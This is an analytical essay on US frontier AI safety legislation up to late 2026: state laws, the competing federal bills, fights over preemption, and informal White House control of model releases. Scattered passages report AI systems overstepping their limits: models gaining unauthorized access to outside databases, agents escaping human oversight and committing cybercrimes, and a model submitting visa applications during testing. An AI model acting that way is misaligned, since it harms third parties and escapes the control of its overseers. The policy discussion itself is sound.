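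No one can tell from a single case how much a willing governor, a quick vote and two existing laws to build on each contributed. But all three seem to have mattered more than the design of the audit, since a milder audit requirement had failed in California.

Illinois's audit requirement shows that states can pass more than disclosure duties. But no state has enacted a rule that sets how safe a frontier model must be or that could stop a developer from releasing one. The Illinois requirement is also untested, and legislators could weaken or repeal it before the first audit in 2028.

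### The California Report and the first year of SB 53

The working group that Newsom set up after his veto published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The report argued for outside checks on the principle of "trust but verify", but endorsed no particular bill. It described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing", which answered Newsom's request for evidence without settling how serious the risks were.

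According to a letter from SB 53's sponsors in the Senate floor analysis, the report recommended that developers disclose their models' risks, the precautions they take and the results of pre-release tests. It also recommended that developers be required to report harmful incidents and that users be allowed to report them voluntarily. Whistleblower protection would cover reports of dangerous conduct even if it broke no existing law, and officials would be able to revise the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers. CSIS says the report also proposed having independent experts test models.

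SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. Legislators also weakened the recommendation on thresholds. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions that set the law's scope. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

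*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), reviews the law a year after it passed and calls it a critical first step that should not be the last. It says that during that year models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

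The concern about incident reports fits the statute's wording. If a model broke into another company's database and nobody was hurt, its developer would probably not have to tell the state, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes or the damage was catastrophic. A law meant to gather evidence about emerging risks may therefore miss many early warnings.

The Carnegie report also discusses basic questions that were still open about how to apply the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues are not neutral judges of the approach, since Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 report and co-wrote this one. He has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. Better evidence should come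 from that office's first annual summary of incidents, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on January 1, 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of what developers have reported.

### Bills in other states, and a new one in California

When CSIS reviewed Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 in June 2026, both were at an early stage. The Massachusetts bill largely follows SB 53, including its thresholds and its optional use of outside evaluators. The Michigan bill would be stricter in requiring audits and covering cheaper models. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. It is weaker than the enacted laws on incident reporting, because developers could decide whether and how to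 report incidents. CSIS thought legislators might well remove both the audits and the coverage of cheaper models before a final vote.

Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system for independent verifiers, a step toward the kind of audit in the Great American AI Act draft. The version enacted in 2026 only directs a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

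California legislators have returned to the audits they gave up in 2025. They now want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 8, 2026). Unlike an annual auditor, one based inside a company could notice a problem while engineers are still training or testing a model. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign the bill if it passes.

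## Why has no frontier safety bill passed Congress?

When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed special interests for Congress not acting. A simpler explanation, which may also apply, is that Congress had very few frontier safety bills to vote on until the summer of 2026. Politicians discussed licensing AI models as early as 2023, but most of the federal bills date from June 2026 or later, and sponsors released the strictest of them in December, a month before the two-year Congress ended. None had become law by then, and neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on one. The bills stalled in committee or while waiting for floor time, so their failure is little evidence of how members would have voted.

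### Frameworks and roadmaps, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the strictest option, licensing, had support from within the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee that May. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea in a short framework for an independent licensing body. But the framework stated only principles, so it gave Congress no legal text to vote on.

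Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a separate effort, much of it in private meetings for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake. They objected to the meetings at the time, although they supported Schumer's aim of bipartisan legislation. The effort ended in May 2024 with a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. On safety, it recommended that Senate committees work out when the law should require developers to test models before release. The roadmap produced no safety mandate mainly because it didn't propose one, though open hearings might have built more public support.

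Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

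### The House bills of summer 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Under the draft, licensed outsiders would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The draft also covered much more than frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists provisions on cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centers, some of which came from other bipartisan bills.

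The House GAAIA discussion draft had opponents on several sides. Many observers thought it was unlikely to get through committee or the House because some companies and members of Congress, including leading House Democrats, opposed it (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws.

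Obernolte and Trahan then separated the frontier provisions from the rest and introduced them in late July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill came seven weeks after the 269-page draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

The bill's duties depended on a developer's size, measured by its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers:

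- Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also need a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and an annual audit of its compliance.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions were good enough.

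The July bill was stricter than the state laws in several respects. The developer of the model that can hack a power company would have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody had been hurt. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk included help with a "cyber weapon" that was not publicly available, so the developer would have to plan for people using its model to hack, as well as for the model acting alone. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that put off its audit for 100 days could be fined up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

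The standard for verifiers was less demanding than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treated precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If a verifier compared expected values, that risk would count as a $100 million loss, and a widely used model could easily bring benefits worth more. The verifier might therefore approve a model whose worst outcome most people would find intolerable.

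On the other hand, verifiers had a reason to be careful. The government could revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill did less to address small but dangerous models, which Newsom had worried about. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made models below it just as dangerous as those above it.

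A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, so the Secretary could stop a model for about four and a half months before having to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and willful defiance would be a crime.

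The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers a right of appeal that they lack when the government controls a release informally, but it could also prevent officials from using other legal powers in an emergency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The narrower bill was easier to handle, but it had lost the June draft's whistleblower provisions, which were a useful means of enforcement.

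Other House members introduced bills on single risks. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act revived an idea close to SB 1047's shutdown duty, which newer state bills had left out. In an account posted by Rep. Lieu's office, supporters described it as a basic safety mechanism for AI agents that can act on their own. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." According to the same account, lawmakers are divided over how aggressively to regulate AI, and the Trump administration has warned that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

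The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would put its main duty on the government. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The bill was a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which AI company employees asked the government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Better monitoring could give Congress evidence for a limit, but this part of the bill would not give CAISI the power to impose one.

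### The Senate draft of September 2026

By September, the senators working on a bipartisan safety bill expected to introduce it within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. These were close to the two provisions of SB 1047 that the states had failed to enact. The draft would also override state AI laws.

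That conflicted with what safety groups wanted. In their September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight and in some cases committed cybercrimes.

The negotiators also had almost no time. On the day of the letter, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November midterms as essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. In December, Hashim and colleagues listed the three serious frontier bills before Congress, and the September draft was not among them.

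### The three strongest bills

The bills on that list are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his announcement (via Targeted News Service). In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

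All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do it:

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
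| How the government can stop a release | Commerce Secretary can block it | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Limits on the pace of development | CAISI could set them | No direct limits | No direct limits |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the other two when the government does nothing. Its licensing rule makes a developer wait for approval, while a blocking power lets the developer go ahead unless the government intervenes. If the regulator had too few experts to examine the model that can hack a power company, the model would stay off the market under the MONITOR Act but could reach customers under the FRONTIER Act. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold up developers under a licensing rule, but put the public at risk under a blocking power.

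Private verifiers may be able to hire specialists more easily than the government can, but they depend on the industry for business. The July FRONTIER Act tried to address this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers were still independent. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, but the government would need enough of them to test each covered model both before the company used it internally and before release.

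The revised FRONTIER Act is the weakest of the three on safety standards because, unlike the SAFE AI Act, it would set no binding federal ones. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Jacobs's office, Maloy said that companies should show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the hacking model broke into a power company without being told to, its developer would be liable for the damage. Liability would be less clear if a criminal told the model what to attack, because the attack might not count as an unintended action. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provided for fines, which go to the government, and its official summary includes no comparable way for victims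 to recover their losses.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating the pace of AI development. Some researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, because progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Under the draft, CAISI could make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, such as how much more computing power they use for each new model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But an administration that saw little danger, or worried more about competition with China, could choose not to use these powers.

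Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not start until 18 months after it became law. If the bill became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, a month before a new president took office. The July FRONTIER Act was faster, with federal rules due within 180 days and the first frameworks and compliance audits due within a year. Hashim and colleagues consider the long delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem because models are improving so quickly. But an earlier start would give the government less time to hire evaluators and write workable standards.

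### Committees and floor time

Leaders of each chamber refer a bill to one or more committees based on its subject, and a committee chair can usually stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. For bills that rely on the Commerce Department, the main committees are House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. IAPP pointed out that Obernolte and Trahan were prominent members of the relevant House subcommittee but had no leadership role on the full committee. They could negotiate and publish a text but not put it on the committee's schedule.

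A broad bill is harder to pass because provisions on schools, workers or energy can bring in other committees, whose chairs may want changes or have other priorities. That was a practical reason to take the frontier rules out of the Great American AI Act, though doing so left behind parts that might have attracted more votes. Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction" on the text, which was sensible because those committees could change the bill or decline to advance it.

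Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote either. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The majority party's leaders control the House schedule, and members had only a few working weeks left before the midterms.

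The short calendar and the leaders' other priorities probably mattered more at that point than opposition to safety rules. The eleven bills covered a range of subjects, so such opposition can't easily explain why all of them were waiting. The bills also had plenty of competition. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. By October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

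Congress did not clear its backlog of AI bills in the weeks after the election. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as waiting in committee, and members were already previewing their plans for the next Congress. Both chambers held AI-related hearings in the first week of December, but these were about the chipmaker Nvidia and the diversion of its chips to China, and did nothing to advance a safety bill.

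### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterms and take control on January 3, 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach the floor and gain the power to subpoena companies. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) predicts that they will use that power in a range of technology investigations. Democratic sponsors who had to ask Republican leaders for a vote will be able to ask leaders of their own party. They will have to reintroduce their bills, which takes little work, but committees will have to consider the bills again.

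The Senate's 60-vote rule will remain a serious obstacle unless senators change it. In a November letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) estimated that Democrats would probably hold up to 56 seats. Even with all 56 votes, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules restrict them to provisions with a real effect on federal spending or revenue, which would probably exclude safety standards. Sponsors could attach a safety measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill, which would save floor time but would still need Republican votes.

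A bill could win four Republican votes. Hawley has worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023, and Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that at least one House Republican will back strict rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. It is unclear whether his safeguards would include blocking a model's release.

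President Trump could also veto a bill. To override him, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. His administration's objections to strict requirements make a veto plausible, but its position has shifted. The White House has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. Officials who already control releases informally may have less reason to object to the principle, though they could still dislike a law that specified how to use that control.

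Democrats also disagree about how to organize the work. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed something similar in his letter, where he also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also wants existing committees to increase their oversight and advance bipartisan bills that require independent evaluations and hold developers liable. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that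 Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest route.

A new committee could give senators a specialist staff and keep AI on the agenda. Whether it sped up legislation would depend on its powers. Select and joint committees often can investigate a subject but can't send bills to the floor, in which case Senate Commerce would still have to approve the text. Giving the new committee that power would require the chairs of existing committees to give up some of theirs, and they might resist. Setting it up would also take time, while sponsors could reintroduce the December bills on the first day.

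The harder problem is writing a bill that enough members of both parties will support. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which removes a major objection that Democrats and safety groups had to the earlier versions. But a single national rule was much of what Republicans and companies stood to gain. Obernolte was the lead sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state frontier laws. The revised version would not override them, and he is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

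## How did the dispute over state law affect federal legislation?

Many people who agree that Congress should regulate frontier models disagree about what should then happen to state laws. Valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can choose to preempt other state laws too. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not.

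Suppose Congress required the developer of the model that can hack a power company only to publish a safety framework. If the law let states require more, the developer would still need the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. If the law barred states from requiring more, Illinois could not enforce its audit rule, and the developer would have fewer duties than before Congress acted.

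Companies want a ceiling mainly because, although the three existing frontier laws overlap heavily, any of the 50 state legislatures could pass a stricter one. A developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so a strict rule in one large state would affect a model sold everywhere. Some legislators also argue that a ceiling is fairer to the public. When Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft, they wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," according to DLA Piper.

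Safety groups and state officials fear that Congress will pass a weak law and then not return to the subject for years. States have been quicker to add duties. Illinois enacted its audit requirement less than a year after California passed a law without one.

### The 2025 moratorium

The first major attempt at preemption included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have overridden. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models and systems. The ban had some exceptions, such as laws that treated AI like any other technology. It would have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were still before their legislatures.

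Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted that she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill. She said she would otherwise have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposed ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. There was disagreement within the industry too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year ban too blunt in a New York Times op-ed and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

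Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the provision on June 29 but abandoned the deal a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, the ban's supporters had little to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The ban also came with no federal duties, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat preemption combined with serious safety rules. But it did show that Republicans would not reliably vote to override their own states.

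### The president's order and recommendations

House Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 by attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December for lack of support. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

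An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier AI laws after this one was issued. The order's threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have discouraged legislators in other states, but it did not protect companies from the laws they most wanted Congress to override.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. The White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. This was a poor exchange for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, because states would have lost their laws on frontier AI without developers taking on comparable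 federal duties.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

The Great American AI Act draft of June 4, 2026, combined federal safety frameworks and outside audits with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper explains that the draft defined development as anything a developer did or directed before deployment. States could still regulate how people used AI, including companion chatbots, and enforce laws that were not specific to AI.

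The main federal duties would also have expired after three years, so neither side was making a permanent concession. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties in some circumstances. But the draft would have displaced the frontier laws in California and New York and the one awaiting signature in Illinois. It would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content, according to Roll Call. Trahan's office described the frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but the draft did not distinguish between the two.

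The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also lists labor unions and consumer advocates among the draft's critics. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

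Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, objected to what the draft offered in exchange for preemption, but not to preemption in principle. He praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, which suggests that he might have supported a strong enough federal law.

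The sponsors tried to meet these objections in the July FRONTIER Act. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that they had narrowed the clause in response to early critics who thought it was too broad. The new clause displaced state rules only on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and it exempted laws that protected minors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors still presented national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

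The narrower clause gave the states less than it seemed to, because it mostly protected laws they might pass in the future. The three existing state laws consist mostly of requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting, so all three would still have lost their main provisions. Read literally, the clause might have let a state ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, but no state has such a ban.

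The bill also had no provision making its ban on state rules depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court had struck down the federal disclosure rules, for example because they violated companies' free speech rights, the ban might have survived. States would then have been unable to fill the gap until Congress acted again.

### Why no majority formed

By the end of 2026, the main participants had taken positions that were hard to combine:

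| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Federal duties with preemption | Obernolte and the other sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act; the senators negotiating in September |
| Federal duties that leave stronger state laws in force | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Schiff; the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act; Trahan since November |
| Preemption with few federal duties | The White House, in its March recommendations |
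| Neither, or as little regulation as possible | Some free-market groups and their allies in Congress |

Some of these positions were probably negotiable, and Trahan's changed during the year. In June, her support for preemption put her at odds with leading Democrats and with safety groups that would normally have been her allies. In July, she and Obernolte narrowed the preemption clause, but this did not satisfy those groups. On November 19, she released a summary, carried by Targeted News Service, of a revised bill that left stronger state laws in place. The bill no longer had a formal Republican sponsor.

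Sponsors in both chambers had to choose whether their bills would preempt state law. In the Senate, the 60-vote rule meant that neither party could pass a bill without votes from the other. A bill with preemption needed votes from Democrats who did not want to override state safety laws. Without preemption, it needed votes from Republicans whose main reason for accepting federal duties was to get a single national rule.

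The state laws also made a deal harder to reach. Before SB 53, safety groups had no state frontier law to lose, so even a modest federal statute would have been a gain. By the summer of 2026 they had three, one of which required audits, and could reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one. Companies had less reason to accept strict federal duties, because the three laws were similar and fairly cheap to follow. The Illinois audit requirement gave companies a new reason to want preemption, but it also meant safety groups would ask for more in return.

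Preemption was not the only obstacle. At least one senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, was willing to negotiate over it. She was in talks with Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, on the September Senate draft, which would have overridden state laws. According to Stan, the dispute in those talks was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks produced no published text before the midterms.

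Preemption probably kept sponsors from building a large bipartisan group early enough to demand a vote. Neither chamber voted on a frontier bill, so nobody can show that preemption defeated one that would otherwise have passed. The December bills avoid the conflict by leaving stronger state laws in force.

### How the administration took control of releases

While Congress argued over these terms, the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law. On June 2, 2026, two days before the Great American AI Act draft came out, Trump signed an executive order setting up two voluntary programs. In one, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would work together to find and fix software flaws. In the other, developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

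Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing, but the same section provides for a government benchmark that could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order alone; he needed an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

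Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls under an existing statute to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, then its two most advanced models. These controls let the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company with millions of users can't easily screen out every foreign national, so a restriction on foreigners can force it to withdraw a product from everyone. The department let the models return on July 1.

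It is doubtful that export law allows this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the law a strained fit. A chatbot gives users answers, which don't exist until someone asks for them, and the bureau that runs export controls has taken the view that potential access of this kind is not a release of technology. The department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The restriction on Anthropic lasted only 19 days, too short for most court challenges to settle the question.

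OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic and before any ruling. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described the voluntary order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

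CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the voluntary framework in August but still not published it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders could not find out, among other things, which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

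In the fall, the administration turned to agreements with the companies. After a White House meeting on September 29, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short of an upcoming agreement, which raised the question of who would enforce it.

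Two weeks later, a new White House task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. The instruction came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The instruction could apply to break-ins that California's reporting rule doesn't cover because nobody is hurt.

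On December 3, the task force agreed on dates with the six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives these commitments:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
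- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and still have no audit a year later.

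### Does informal control make a law unnecessary?

The best argument for acting without legislation is speed. The administration restricted Anthropic's models about two months after the company announced Mythos, while Congress has been discussing licensing since 2023. The accord should also put auditors in place a year before the Illinois requirement begins. If the framework or the accord works badly, officials can change it without waiting for Congress. Some opponents of regulation would go further and leave standards to the industry. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute argued that practitioners would develop better standards through experience than regulators could by guessing, and that government licensing could protect established companies from new competitors.

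But informal systems are easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, and the published commitments include no penalties. Export controls do little about dangers that arise before release. They could keep a model that can hack a power company away from foreign customers, but they would not require the developer to test it before letting its own engineers use it.

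The arguments that informal control makes a law more urgent are stronger, and they come from people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including some that restrict speech. Conner gave the hypothetical example of officials letting one political party use a new model before an election and keeping it from the other. With secret rules, the public might never find out.

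Without published standards, outsiders have little basis for judging why the government acted against Anthropic's Mythos model. The Defense Department was already fighting the company in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system arbitrary and mentioned the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic more than responding to its model. Conner, who is not sympathetic to the administration, thought the action might have been legitimate. A statute could require officials to state their reasons and let developers challenge them in court, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done.

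Passing a law would not by itself make the decisions independent, though. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center, formerly CAISI, had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI wide powers. If Congress gave those powers to an office that took informal instructions from the White House, it could make the lack of independence permanent. The case for a law therefore depends on its including published criteria, court review and some protection for the people who run the tests.

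It is unclear whether informal control makes Congress more likely to act. Some companies may now prefer a predictable statute. By late June, some in the industry already longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). But Republican leaders can cite the accord as evidence that the problem is under control, and a law would take away some of the administration's freedom.

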